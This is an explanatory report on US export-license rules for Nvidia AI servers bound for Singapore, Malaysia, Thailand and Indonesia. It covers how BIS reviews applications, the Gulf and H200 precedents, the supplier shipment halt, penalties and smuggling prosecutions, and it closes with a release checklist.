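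### Aolani and ByteDance

Aolani, a Singapore company, planned to lease computing power to ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. After the rule came out, banks suspended $500 million in credit for a project linked to ByteDance, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia suspends server shipments to 4 countries, FT says* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

The banks had reason to stop. A lender to a data center normally expects to be repaid from the rent, and Aolani may be unable to collect rent from ByteDance without a license. General Prohibition 10 also applies to lenders, so a bank that paid out the money anyway might itself be taking a legal risk.

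The 90-day period probably doesn't help Aolani, because a plan to lease is not an existing service. If ByteDance was using part of the cluster on a significant scale before November 19, Aolani could try to get a license for that part by February. Everything else needs a license first. The server maker would normally apply for it if the servers have not arrived, but Aolani would have to get it if they are in place.

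The project would not be viable if Aolani stayed below the threshold. At about $300,000 per eight-chip H100 server, $500 million would buy more than 13,000 chips with a total of about 211 million TPP, over 17 times the threshold. Even a tenth of the money would buy more chips than the threshold allows. The 757 chips that Aolani could lease to ByteDance without a license would cost less than $30 million, and their rent could not repay a $500 million loan.

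ByteDance has a better claim to the recommender exemption than almost any other Chinese company, since recommending videos is the core of its business. But it also develops the Doubao chatbot and its language models, so Aolani would need a cluster that ByteDance used only for recommendations, and some way to verify that. The banks would also have to accept that their borrower's main source of income could become unlawful if ByteDance ran the wrong program, and they might reasonably refuse.

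Aolani could also replace ByteDance with tenants from outside the restricted countries. This would remove the end-use problem, but if the site is in Singapore or Malaysia, any undelivered servers would still need a license because of their destination. An American tenant might not change that, since Aolani would still be the company receiving the machines. Moving the undelivered servers to a country such as Japan would avoid the destination requirement, and if Aolani also found new tenants, it might not need a license. It would then have to persuade the banks to finance a project in another country, without the customer that had justified the loan.

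## Applying for a license and how Washington decides

Aolani and most other buyers of the halted servers can't receive them in Southeast Asia until someone gets a license. BIS receives the application, but the State, Defense and Energy departments can object to it.

Suppose a Singapore-owned cloud provider orders 50 racks of GB300 chips from an American server maker. The racks hold 3,600 chips with a combined TPP of 216 million. The provider rents only to local companies, so the order needs a license solely because of its destination.

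### Who applies

Who may apply for a license depends partly on where the racks ship from. Under part 748 of the EAR, only a person in the United States may apply to export from the United States, and that person is normally the exporter. If the racks leave from Texas, the server maker applies. If they leave from a plant in Taiwan, the shipment is a reexport, and either the server maker or its foreign customer may apply. The customer could also apply for an in-country transfer, for example if a distributor already has the racks in a Singapore warehouse. The server maker would probably prefer to apply itself in every case, because it faces a penalty if the paperwork is wrong.

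Nvidia isn't the obvious applicant, since it sells the chips to the server maker and doesn't ship the racks. It would apply for chips it exports itself. It can still help the applicant by supplying technical specifications, and it has years of experience with BIS from its sales to China.

A cloud provider that already rents significant compute to a Chinese company has to apply for a license itself, because its servers arrived long ago and neither Nvidia nor the server maker is a party to the rental.

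A company that receives a license can't transfer it to another company without BIS's written approval. If the Singapore provider split its order between Dell and Supermicro, each would need its own license, and officials would have to review the same customer twice.

### What goes into the application

Companies apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security through an online system called SNAP-R and track their applications in another called STELA. On the form, they list the parties to the sale, the classification, quantity and value of the goods, and what the end user will do with them.

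BIS decides only on properly completed applications that include all the relevant facts and required documents. It can return a weak application without acting on it, which isn't a denial but means the applicant has to start again. For the 50 racks, a server maker would be wise to attach the contract, the TPP calculation, the data center's address and the results of its customer vetting. A cloud provider applying to continue a rental would also need to list its restricted-country customers and how much computing power each can use.

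The hardest choice may be how broadly to describe the end use. A license covers only the transaction described in the application and its supporting documents. If the server maker writes that the Singapore provider has only local customers, the license will not cover serving a large Chinese customer who arrives a year later. Asking in advance for permission to serve such customers makes a fairly easy application difficult. The narrow description is probably better, because the provider can apply again when it has a real customer.

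Information about license applications is confidential unless the Commerce Department decides to release it. Outsiders therefore can't look up whether Dell or Supermicro has applied for a license for Malaysia, and either company's silence is poor evidence that it hasn't.

### The review and its time limits

An executive order from 1995 and part 750 of the EAR set the timetable for license decisions. Part 750 isn't among the ten parts that the Bureau of Industry and Security lists as amended by the November rule, so the usual timetable should apply.

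| Stage | Who acts | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check and referral | BIS | 9 | 9 |
| Recommendations | State, Defense and Energy | 30 | 39 |
| Decision on a disagreement | Chair of the Operating Committee | 14 | 53 |
| Appeal and vote | Advisory Committee on Export Policy | 5 + 11 | 69 |
| Appeal and vote | Export Administration Review Board | 5 + 11 | 85 |
| Final appeal | The President | 5 | 90 |

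Most applications go no further than the second stage. A department that makes no recommendation within its 30 days counts as having no objection. If all the departments agree, BIS issues the license or tells the applicant it intends to refuse it.

If the four departments reviewing an application disagree, it goes to the Operating Committee, where their officials discuss it and a chair from Commerce decides, with or without a majority. A department that disagrees with the decision has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where more senior officials vote. Further appeals go to the cabinet secretaries on the Export Administration Review Board and then to the President. If Defense thought the Singapore provider was a front for a Chinese company and Commerce didn't, Defense could therefore keep the application open for weeks, even if no other department agreed.

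A decision can take longer than 90 days. The clock stops while officials inspect the buyer before licensing or wait for a foreign government's assurance about how the buyer will use the goods. It also stops if the applicant agrees to a delay, which the applicant may find hard to refuse. If the government misses the deadline, the application is not automatically approved.

BIS gave providers 90 days to obtain licenses for existing rentals, but the government may take that long to decide on an application, which leaves no time to prepare one. A provider that filed on November 19, the day the rule took effect, could receive its answer on February 17, the last day of its grace period, and the government would still have met its deadline. If the provider filed on December 1, the government would have until March 1 to decide.

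When BIS intends to deny an application, it sends the applicant a letter explaining why, and the applicant has 20 days to respond. The applicant can then appeal within the Commerce Department. Courts offer little help because Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the law normally used to challenge federal agencies.

### How the reviewers are supposed to lean

BIS attaches a review policy to each license requirement. Under a presumption of approval, officials need a reason to refuse a license. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant has to give them an unusually good reason to grant one. Case-by-case review starts with no presumption either way.

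The Bureau of Industry and Security promises case-by-case review for the end-use license requirement. It does not state a review policy in the paragraph introducing the requirement for the five countries, so the policy for those countries is harder to determine.

BIS has rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule's licensing policy, so nobody should count on its presumption of approval or its quota. eCFR's *Regional stability*, the government's online text of § 742.6, still contains both in its June 2026 version. For most countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, it presumes approval until the country's licensed total for 2025 to 2027 reaches 790 million TPP, and sets a policy of denial after that. The limit equals about 49,900 H100s or 182 GB300 racks, so the order for 50 racks would use more than a quarter of Singapore's quota.

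The same section has a general policy that covers § 742.6(a)(6), the paragraph in which BIS placed the new requirement for the five countries. It calls for case-by-case review of whether an export could add to a country's military capabilities in a way that upsets the balance of a region. This policy should apply if no more specific one does, so case-by-case review is the safest assumption for an order from a Singaporean or Malaysian company. The test doesn't suit such orders well, because a local cloud provider's servers are unlikely to upset the military balance in Southeast Asia. BIS listed the five countries because it fears diversion, so the applicant should focus on showing that the servers will stay where they are installed and who will use them.

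Buyers with Chinese parent companies are much less likely to get a license. In its January 2026 rule on the H200, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept a presumption of denial for sales to such companies outside China. If an application falls under more than one review policy, the presumption of denial prevails. How BIS treats other Thai buyers therefore matters little for a Chinese company's subsidiary in Thailand.

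These policies treat some similar transactions differently. If ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary applied to buy 1,000 GB300s, officials would start from a presumption of denial, but if it rented the same chips from a Singapore provider, they would review the rental case by case. That difference makes sense because a provider can cut off a renter, while a seller can't easily get its chips back. It is harder to explain why a Chinese company can get case-by-case review for H200s sent from the United States to Shanghai but faces a presumption of denial if it wants them in Bangkok.

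### One license for many shipments

A license can cover many shipments. It states a quantity and a value, and the holder can ship in batches up to those limits until the license expires, usually after four years. The server maker could ask for 200 racks instead of 50 if the Singapore provider had credible plans for them. It couldn't ship any unused quantity to a customer in Malaysia, because the license covers only the parties named in it. A server maker with 30 customers in the five countries can therefore expect to file about 30 applications.

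BIS can also attach conditions to a license. It commonly forbids resale without permission and requires records or delivery reports. For AI servers, it could also require inspections, delivery in stages, or a cap on how much computing power companies from restricted countries can use. For example, it could approve ten racks and release the other 40 after an inspection, which would limit the harm if it had misjudged the buyer. The license holder must tell the other parties which conditions apply to them, so the conditions usually appear in the sales contract.

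The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created the Data Center Validated End User program in the fall of 2024 to make separate applications unnecessary, but according to Gayed, the November rule deleted it. The program predated the AI Diffusion Rule, so the end of that rule would not by itself have removed it, but BIS lists part 748, which contained the program, among the parts it amended. A provider in Johor would be safer assuming that the program is closed.

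BIS has scaled back a similar status before. According to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, the Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK hynix lost their validated status for chipmaking equipment and received annual licenses instead. An annual license would save a large cloud provider in Malaysia a good deal of paperwork. But a cloud provider's users change every month, while Samsung and SK hynix use the equipment in their own factories. A lender would also hesitate to finance a data center over five years if its right to buy servers might end after one year.

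### Why guidance and decisions may be slow

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule its officers have to apply. Neither body votes in the ordinary license review. BIS could answer applicants' questions on its own, but the White House might then correct it. It seems more likely to consult the drafters first, which takes time.

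The unusual authorship could also help some buyers. If the National Security Council wanted a particular buyer to get its servers, it could press all four departments to agree. This would help a politically important project more than a mid-sized provider in Penang.

Officials also have few earlier decisions to follow when judging whether a rental is acceptable, because BIS had no reason to license rentals under its old opinions on cloud computing.

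The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took a year to clarify whether the older license requirement for Chinese-owned buyers was still in force after May 2025, which was a simpler question. A similar wait would put the first guidance on the November rule in late 2027. The wait will probably be shorter, because the February deadline will force BIS to deal with some applications before then, but companies shouldn't plan on detailed guidance this winter.

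The evidence on BIS's capacity is mixed and partly old. In fiscal year 2023, BIS handled nearly 38,000 applications, taking an average of 38 days on each and denying about 2%. In August 2025, Reuters reported that turmoil at the agency had stalled thousands of applications, and an American official said the backlog was the longest in more than 30 years. Congress has since raised the agency's budget by nearly a quarter, to about $235 million for fiscal year 2026. But new licensing officers need training, and few people know both export law and AI hardware.

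The five countries may add only a few hundred applications a year, a small share of the total, but these applications will be much harder to review than average. A routine application might concern a machine tool for a known factory, while one for a large cluster requires officials to judge a chain of owners and renters.

Congress also gives officials a reason to be careful. Morrison Foerster describes predictions of intense congressional oversight of how the administration handles chip diversion. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill against renting AI chips to Chinese companies, by a vote of 369 to 22, according to Introl. If BIS licensed a cluster that later turned out to serve the Chinese military, the officials who approved it would have to explain themselves to Congress, but they are unlikely to be summoned over an extra three-month wait for a Malaysian company.

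### The Gulf licenses

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia needed licenses for advanced AI chips years before Malaysia and Singapore did, so their experience is the closest precedent for the destination license requirement. President Trump visited both countries in May 2025 and announced large AI projects there. On November 19, 2025, the Commerce Department authorized G42 of the Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to each buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 GB300s, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

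The government issued those licenses six months after the President's announcements. Delivery took longer, because a supplier can't ship before it has a license and then has to build and install the machines. Microsoft said it received licenses a little earlier, in September 2025, for its own data centers in the Emirates. Those licenses covered the equivalent of 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips.

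The amounts are encouraging for Southeast Asia because they show that Washington was willing to license very large clusters in places where it had worried about diversion to China. At 60,000 TPP per chip, 35,000 GB300s come to 2.1 billion TPP, more than two and a half times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed most countries over three years.

Other companies will find it hard to get licenses the way G42 and Humain did. Both have close ties to their governments, which negotiated directly with the White House and promised huge investments in the United States. A private cloud provider in Johor has no head of state to negotiate for it and can't offer comparable investment. Southeast Asia also has many such providers, so Washington can't meet most of the demand there by approving two companies.

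Microsoft's licenses are an even weaker guide, because American buyers are exempt and a similar Microsoft project in Southeast Asia wouldn't need a license for its destination. The applications that do reach BIS will come disproportionately from the buyers it trusts least. For them, six months looks like a fair guess for a large first license, though a small provider with simple ownership might get one sooner.

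### The H200 licenses

President Trump announced on December 8, 2025, that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and the rule that made this possible took effect on January 15, 2026, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). In late February, Nvidia told investors that the US government had approved small amounts of H200s for Chinese customers but that it had yet to earn any revenue from them.

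The Bureau of Industry and Security attached an unusually long list of conditions. The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, which admits the H200 and AMD's MI325X but excludes Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Besides vetting the customer and its remote users, the applicant has to show that:

- its exports won't delay any order from an American customer for use in the United States;
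- making the chips for China won't take foundry capacity away from similar or better chips for American users;
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau won't exceed half of what it has shipped to customers for use in the United States;
- an independent American laboratory will test every shipment before it leaves.

The volume condition limits exports to China to half of domestic sales, so if Nvidia had shipped 200,000 H200s to American customers, it could send no more than 100,000 to China. Foundries in Taiwan make these chips, so to meet the testing condition Nvidia has to bring them to a laboratory in the United States. Covington expects that they would then be subject to a 25% tariff, which would be $7,500 on a $30,000 chip.

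The list helps applicants because they know what to prepare. BIS could publish a similar list for the five countries, and a server maker might well accept burdensome conditions in exchange for a predictable answer. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, argued in a bureau press release that controlled H200 sales to China would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. If that justifies selling to a Chinese company, it should be an even stronger reason to sell to a Singaporean one with local customers.

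The comparison is poor in other respects. BIS designed the H200 conditions to keep China behind the United States, so they limit the quality and number of chips. BIS could not use either limit to judge whether a buyer in Southeast Asia is honest. A ceiling of 21,000 TPP would also exclude the GB300 racks in the Singapore order and most other current servers.

An American license was not enough for Nvidia to sell H200s in China, because China's government also had to let the chips in, and it wanted its companies to buy Chinese ones. Singapore and Malaysia want the servers, so a license to export there should lead to deliveries much more quickly.

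### What the host governments can offer

The governments of the four Southeast Asian countries can make an American license easier to approve. Since July 14, 2025, Malaysia has required a permit and at least 30 days' notice from anyone who exports, transships or moves high-performance American AI chips through the country. An applicant can cite this as a second barrier against smuggling, since a dishonest buyer in Johor would have to evade Malaysian officials as well as break its own promises.

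The permit doesn't cover rentals. If a data center in Johor rents 5,000 chips to a Chinese company, the chips stay in Malaysia, so nobody needs a Malaysian permit. To help control rentals, Malaysia would have to make data centers disclose their large foreign customers, or at least keep records that American inspectors could see. It has moved partway toward cooperating. Two days after the US government filed the rule, CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reported the Malaysian government's position that the industry has to follow it. Malaysia has a strong reason to cooperate, as CNA puts investment in its data centers since 2021 at nearly $100 billion. But Prime Minister Anwar's objection to limits on investors from other countries suggests that Malaysia won't agree to turn away Chinese customers.

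In February 2025, Singapore prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had deceived server suppliers about who would end up with the machines. The transactions were worth about $390 million, and Singapore's law minister named Dell and Supermicro as the suppliers. The case matters for licensing because an application relies heavily on the buyer's statements. If a buyer can go to prison in Singapore for lying to Dell, a reviewer in Washington has more reason to trust its signed statement. But the charges were for fraud under Singapore law, and a provider that truthfully tells Dell about its Chinese customers commits no fraud, even if it needs an American license to serve them.

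Singapore's statements since the rule came out have been cooperative but general. On November 16, a government spokesperson called the country a "trusted international business hub" and said that it didn't condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). The next day, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses* (Ng, 2026) reported that the digital minister, Josephine Teo, was asking for "trusted access" for legitimate companies. Officials were still studying the rule. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) warned that it could end the region's data center boom.

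None of this is a formal assurance, in which one government promises another that particular goods will go to a particular use. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let some countries double their quotas in return for such assurances. "Trusted access" could mean something similar, for example a list of providers that Singapore inspects and vouches for. BIS would then have less to check in each application, but it would have to trust Singapore's inspectors. The fraud case can be used to argue for or against trusting them, because the authorities did catch the alleged deception, but only after the servers had gone on to Malaysia.

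The US government has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion, but the Bureau of Industry and Security doesn't define "tolerate" in its warning. The word could cover countries that fail to stop smuggling they don't know about, or only those that ignore evidence of it. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the rule doesn't give the evidence for listing each country. Without that evidence, Thailand can't tell what it would have to fix to get off the list or to avoid something worse.

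One of the threatened measures, a new license requirement, would have little effect on the five countries because they already face one. Import restrictions would be more serious for Malaysia, which sells many electronics to the United States. They would also hurt American buyers, so Washington would probably use them only after a flagrant violation.

A host government that wants to help should give its assurances before individual applications depend on them. The 90-day clock stops while Washington waits for a foreign government's assurance, so requesting one for every order could delay each license. A standing agreement covering all vetted data centers in Singapore would avoid most of that delay.

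## Holding, redirecting or releasing the halted orders

A first license for a large order could take around six months. In the meantime, Nvidia, Dell and Supermicro have to decide what to do with servers they have built or promised. They can stop all shipments to the four countries, as Nvidia reportedly told its partners to do, or review each order and ship whatever the rule allows.

### What the halt covers

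An order from a Malaysian-owned company needs a license, so holding it simply follows the rule. Nvidia had a choice only about orders it could lawfully ship, mainly those from American companies with sites in the region. No published account settles whether it stopped these too. TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026) mentions no exception, so a literal reading would include an American cloud company's site in Johor. But the article is mostly about cloud providers that serve Chinese companies, and the Financial Times' sources may have meant only those providers.

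Brazil's position is just as unclear, since neither Business Standard nor Inquisitr's *Nvidia orders 4-country server shipment halt, Financial Times reports* (2026) mentions the country. Suppliers can't lawfully ship to Brazilian companies without a license, whether or not Nvidia's instruction covered them. Nvidia may have dealt with Brazil separately, or Brazilian orders may have been too few for anyone to mention to a reporter.

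Inquisitr reported that it was also unknown whether the halt was related to the blacklisting of Megaspeed, which it dates to November 25 and AsiaOne dates to November 23. If the two were related, sorting out the license requirements might not end the halt.

### Stopping everything or sorting the orders

Suppose an American cloud company has ordered 500 eight-chip H100 servers for a site in Johor, for about $150 million. The exporter can ship them without a license if it files the reports and the site has no large Chinese renters. If it holds them for six months anyway, financing them costs about $4.5 million at 6% interest. The buyer loses far more, because the 4,000 chips could have earned it about $35 million in that time at $2 per chip-hour.

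If the exporter ships and is wrong, for example about the buyer's parent being American, BIS can impose a penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction, or $300 million. An exporter that weighed only its interest cost against that maximum would hold the servers if it saw more than a 1.5% chance of paying it. BIS often settles for much less, so the real break-even point is probably higher, and the exporter should also count the risk of losing the customer. Suppliers are still likely to be more cautious than their customers would like, because they bear most of the risk of shipping while customers bear most of the cost of waiting.

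A full halt also creates some liability. American commercial law generally excuses a seller whose delay comes from complying in good faith with a government regulation. That should protect a server maker waiting for a license, but it may not protect one that holds an order the rule allows, especially if its only reason is that Nvidia told it to. Much depends on the contract, since sellers often make delivery dates subject to export approval and the supply of parts.

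Nvidia could still have had sensible reasons to stop exempt orders. It doesn't deal directly with most of the buyers, and it can enforce an instruction about four countries without knowing who owns each buyer. The exemption also depends on reports that the server maker has to file, and Nvidia can't tell who will rent the machines from the fact that a buyer has its headquarters in the US.

Nvidia also has a political reason to be careful about approving doubtful shipments, because senators may read the emails approving them. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on December 3, the chairman, Tim Scott, complained that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) also records Scott saying he would demand that Nvidia preserve all documents on the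 matter. The hearing came after the halt, but its date was public by the time the Financial Times reported the halt.

These reasons justify a full halt for a week or two, while suppliers work out what the rule requires. They are weaker after that, at least for well-known companies that are clearly headquartered in the United States.

### Penalties and recent cases

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a person who willfully exports without a required license faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. BIS can impose an administrative penalty without proving willfulness. In 2025 the maximum was about $374,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. BIS can also take away a company's right to export, which could hurt a server maker with customers around the world more than any fine.

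The choice between halting and shipping closely resembles one that hard drive makers faced in August 2020, when BIS extended its foreign direct product rule to more goods for the Chinese company Huawei. Seagate's two large competitors stopped selling to Huawei, but Seagate read the rule differently and carried on. BIS found that Seagate had shipped more than 7.4 million drives without a license over about a year, and in 2023 the company agreed to pay $300 million. Nvidia's lawyers would have good reason to remember that case before relying on their own reading of a new rule.

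In the most serious recent case against people at a server maker, the Justice Department charged a Supermicro co-founder and two others in March 2026 with conspiring to divert servers to China. Prosecutors allege that the scheme involved about $2.5 billion in sales to a company in Southeast Asia, and that the defendants used dummy servers to deceive inspectors. They did not charge Supermicro itself. Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro fires several employees following investigation* reports the company's claim that senior management did not know about the transactions. That claim is hard to reconcile with the charges against a co-founder, though charges aren't proof.

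Prosecutors have pursued smaller sellers too. In October 2025, the Texas company Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty in a case over at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. In Taiwan, prosecutors detained the general manager of Albatron Technology on June 30, 2026, on suspicion of smuggling Supermicro's AI servers, according to *Albatron GM detained in Nvidia-linked Supermicro smuggling probe* (Chen, 2026). Albatron was an authorized distributor of American brands, so a server maker can't rely on that status instead of checking where its machines go.

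Supermicro denied that the authorities had raided its Taiwan office (Focus Taiwan, *Supermicro says Taiwan office not raided, cooperating with export probe*, 2026). It attributed any misconduct to individual employees, whom it had suspended (Chen, *Supermicro*, 2026). In November, Singapore disputed Supermicro's claims that it was cooperating there, and the company's shares fell 23% (Scott, *Singapore Disputes Super Micro's (NASDAQ: SMCI) Cooperation Claims*, 2026).

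The smuggling investigations had already led Nvidia to tighten its checks on AI servers by July, according to *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further* (Chen, 2026). The investigations may also help explain why Nvidia would choose a full halt. To release orders one by one, Nvidia would have to trust its partners' staff and distributors to identify buyers honestly, and prosecutors in two countries suspect people in those jobs of helping to smuggle servers.

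### How Nvidia can hold its partners to the halt

Nvidia's strongest leverage over a server maker is the supply of chips. Dell (2026) sold $22.0 billion of AI servers in its October quarter and ended it with $132.3 billion in unfilled AI orders, or six quarters of sales at that rate. Most of that backlog presumably depends on chips that Nvidia has yet to deliver. *戴尔：AI服务器积压订单突破1320亿美元* (杨, 2026) reports that Dell's chief operating officer, Jeff Clarke, expects the shortage to be worse in 2027 than in 2026. Nvidia can therefore put pressure on Dell by filling a competitor's order first, without threatening a penalty.

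Contract terms can make this control more precise. Nvidia could require a server maker to name the final customer before Nvidia releases the chips, to deliver only to that customer and to accept audits. It could also provide repairs and software support only for sales it has approved. Such terms would be reasonable for controlled goods, but no account of the halt describes the contracts, so it isn't clear which of these terms they include.

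An instruction from Nvidia can also change the server maker's legal position. If Nvidia tells Dell why it doubts a particular buyer, Dell would be taking a serious risk by shipping before resolving the doubt. A bare instruction to stop all orders for Malaysia has less effect because it gives Dell no new information about any one buyer.

Nvidia has less control over chips that a server maker has already paid for. Dell could probably ship a finished server to an American buyer in Johor against Nvidia's wishes if its contract allowed it, but one order would hardly be worth the dispute.

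### What to do with the servers

Holding the servers suits a buyer that is likely to get a license, such as a Singapore company with simple ownership and only local customers. Interest on a $150 million order costs about $750,000 a month, before storage and insurance. The servers may also lose value as Nvidia releases faster chips, although the shortage should slow the decline.

A long wait is riskier if the buyer may run out of money. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that even before the rule came out, banking executives said about half of financing deals for planned data centers in Malaysia had stalled. A server maker that holds machines for such a project could get its license in May and find that the buyer can't pay. It should ask for proof of funding both now and before delivery.

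The shortage makes it fairly easy to sell the servers in another country. An order for Japan needs no license based on its destination, but the exporter has to vet the new buyer and its renters from scratch. It should be suspicious if the new buyer is a sister company of the old one, or if nobody can explain how a site in Osaka found room for 500 servers in a week. If the exporter knows that the servers will go on from Japan to Malaysia, it still needs a license. Servers already in a Malaysian warehouse also need a Malaysian permit to leave.

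Some redirected servers will need new parts. A rack built for one data center's power supply and liquid cooling may not fit another's, so the newest machines could be harder to redirect than ordinary eight-chip servers.

Selling the halted servers to an American cloud company would let them stay in Southeast Asia, where the buildings and electricity are ready. The company could install them in Johor and even rent them to the Malaysian provider that first ordered them. On its face this seems lawful, since the rental sends no hardware to the provider, as long as the provider doesn't pass significant compute on to Chinese companies. But BIS might treat it as evasion if the American company did little more than lend its name. The sale would also be impossible for now if Nvidia's halt covers American buyers.

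Canceling makes most sense for orders that BIS will almost certainly refuse to license, such as one from a Chinese company's subsidiary in Thailand. The supplier returns any deposit and can sell the machines to someone else at once. Canceling is more drastic for other buyers, who lose their place in the queue and may wait a year or more for another.

For most halted orders, the best choice is probably to sell the existing machines elsewhere and apply for a license to supply the original buyer from later production. That way, nobody pays for idle hardware. The buyer would still have to wait for its machines after the license arrived, so it would want a written promise of a delivery slot.

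### How much money is at stake

Nvidia booked $104 billion in revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, up 72% in a year, according to TechSpot, which adds that the subsidiary also books some of Nvidia's revenue from Taiwan and China. This is the largest figure in the coverage, but it is little help in understanding the halt because it measures where Nvidia records sales, and many of the servers are elsewhere.

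According to Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2025, customers with billing addresses in Singapore accounted for 18% of revenue, but shipments to Singapore were less than 2% of revenue, or at most about $2.6 billion. If shipments were the same proportion of the $104 billion in billings, they would be less than $12 billion. That is a very rough guess, because the proportion is almost two years old, the subsidiary's accounts may use a different basis, and Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia are not included.

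Dell seems to have expected little short-term damage. On November 24, five days after the license requirements began, it raised its AI server revenue forecast for the fiscal year ending in January 2027 from $74 billion to $78 billion, according to CBINEWS's *戴尔科技集团公布 2027 财年第三财季财报* (2026). Dell may have prepared the forecast before hearing from Nvidia, or assumed that it could sell the servers to someone else.

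The forecast and the backlog are worldwide figures, and the accounts of the halt do not include a value for the stopped orders. If 1% of Dell's backlog were bound for the affected countries, those orders would be worth about $1.3 billion. Clarke described the quarter's $60.2 billion in new orders as "rigorously vetted for customer quality and access to capital, land and power". Those checks would help show that a site is real and that the customer can pay, but Clarke's list does not include checking who will rent the machines.

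A delay would also cost the suppliers less than the full value of the orders. While chips are in short supply, suppliers can resell those meant for Malaysia to a buyer in Texas in the same quarter. The buyers in Southeast Asia have no similar way to make up for the lost orders.

### Developments after November 26

As of December 5, there were no reports that deliveries to the four countries had resumed or that BIS had changed the rule. There were also no reports that Nvidia, Dell or Supermicro had applied for licenses, but such applications are confidential.

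The Financial Times' sources saw little sign that Nvidia would hold back from carrying out the rule, according to TechSpot, though some people had hoped that Jensen Huang's return as chief executive would soften enforcement. The Star's *Jensen Huang's return steadies Nvidia* (2026) likewise reported no sign on November 28 that the export curbs or the scrutiny in Washington were easing.

On December 1, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said his government had asked the United States for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips. CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that Malaysian authorities lacked proper records of the customers. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) says the request was meant to prevent illegal re-exports to China.

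Washington may not have a complete list to give. Exporters normally name the foreign recipient in an electronic filing when a server leaves the United States, and US law restricts the release of those filings. A shipment from Taiwan to Malaysia doesn't go through that system. Dell, Supermicro and their distributors should know their own buyers, so they may be a better source.

House lawmakers questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on December 1. Two days later, he told the Senate committee that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China but maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The committee authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17. That hearing would be an obvious time to ask when BIS will explain how to apply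 for a license.

*Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), a written submission to the committee, announced two new posts, a chief compliance officer and a vice president of global intelligence, along with a board committee on national security and export controls. It doesn't mention the halt or license applications, but it does mention Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia has deployed to help detect and prevent chip smuggling. This technology could help show that a server is still in Johor, but not who is renting it.

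Huang also said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it "believed" was diverting them or would do so. The EAR's standard for knowledge was lower than belief, so Nvidia could have sincerely trusted a customer and still have legally known of a violation. For the halted orders, the supplier therefore needs documents, because a salesperson's confidence in the buyer is not enough.

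### A checklist for releasing one order

BIS has not published a release checklist for these orders, so this one combines the license requirements with BIS's older guidance and ordinary export practice. A server maker should keep the documents for at least five years, the usual period under the EAR.

| What the server maker has to establish | Document that shows it |
|---|---|
| The product's classification and TPP | Nvidia's classification statement and a TPP worksheet |
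| The final installation address | Purchase order, data center lease and the operator's signed confirmation |
| The headquarters of the buyer and its ultimate parent | Registry extracts for each company in the chain, group accounts and a signed ownership statement |
| Whether any party is on a US government blacklist | Dated search results for the buyer, its owners, the data center and the freight forwarder |
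| Who is paying | Loan agreement, bank confirmation or audited accounts |
| Whether the site can run the servers | Electricity contract and a site visit report |
| Who will rent the computing power, including at linked sites | Customer list with headquarters and TPP for each customer, and a network description |
| An answer to every red flag | Memo signed by a compliance officer outside the sales team |
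| Legal authority to ship | The BIS license, or a signed memo explaining why the order doesn't need one |
| For an exempt American buyer, readiness to report | Draft entry for the next monthly report, with a named person responsible for filing it |
| For a licensed order, that the shipment fits the license | Running total of quantity and value, and the buyer's signed acceptance of the conditions |
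| Nvidia's agreement to the release | Written confirmation that identifies the order and the buyer |
| Any permit the host country requires | Copy of the permit, such as Malaysia's for servers leaving or passing through the country |
| For a shipment from the United States, the export filing | Confirmation from the government's Automated Export System |
| Delivery to the right place | Signed delivery receipt and a list of serial numbers checked at the site |
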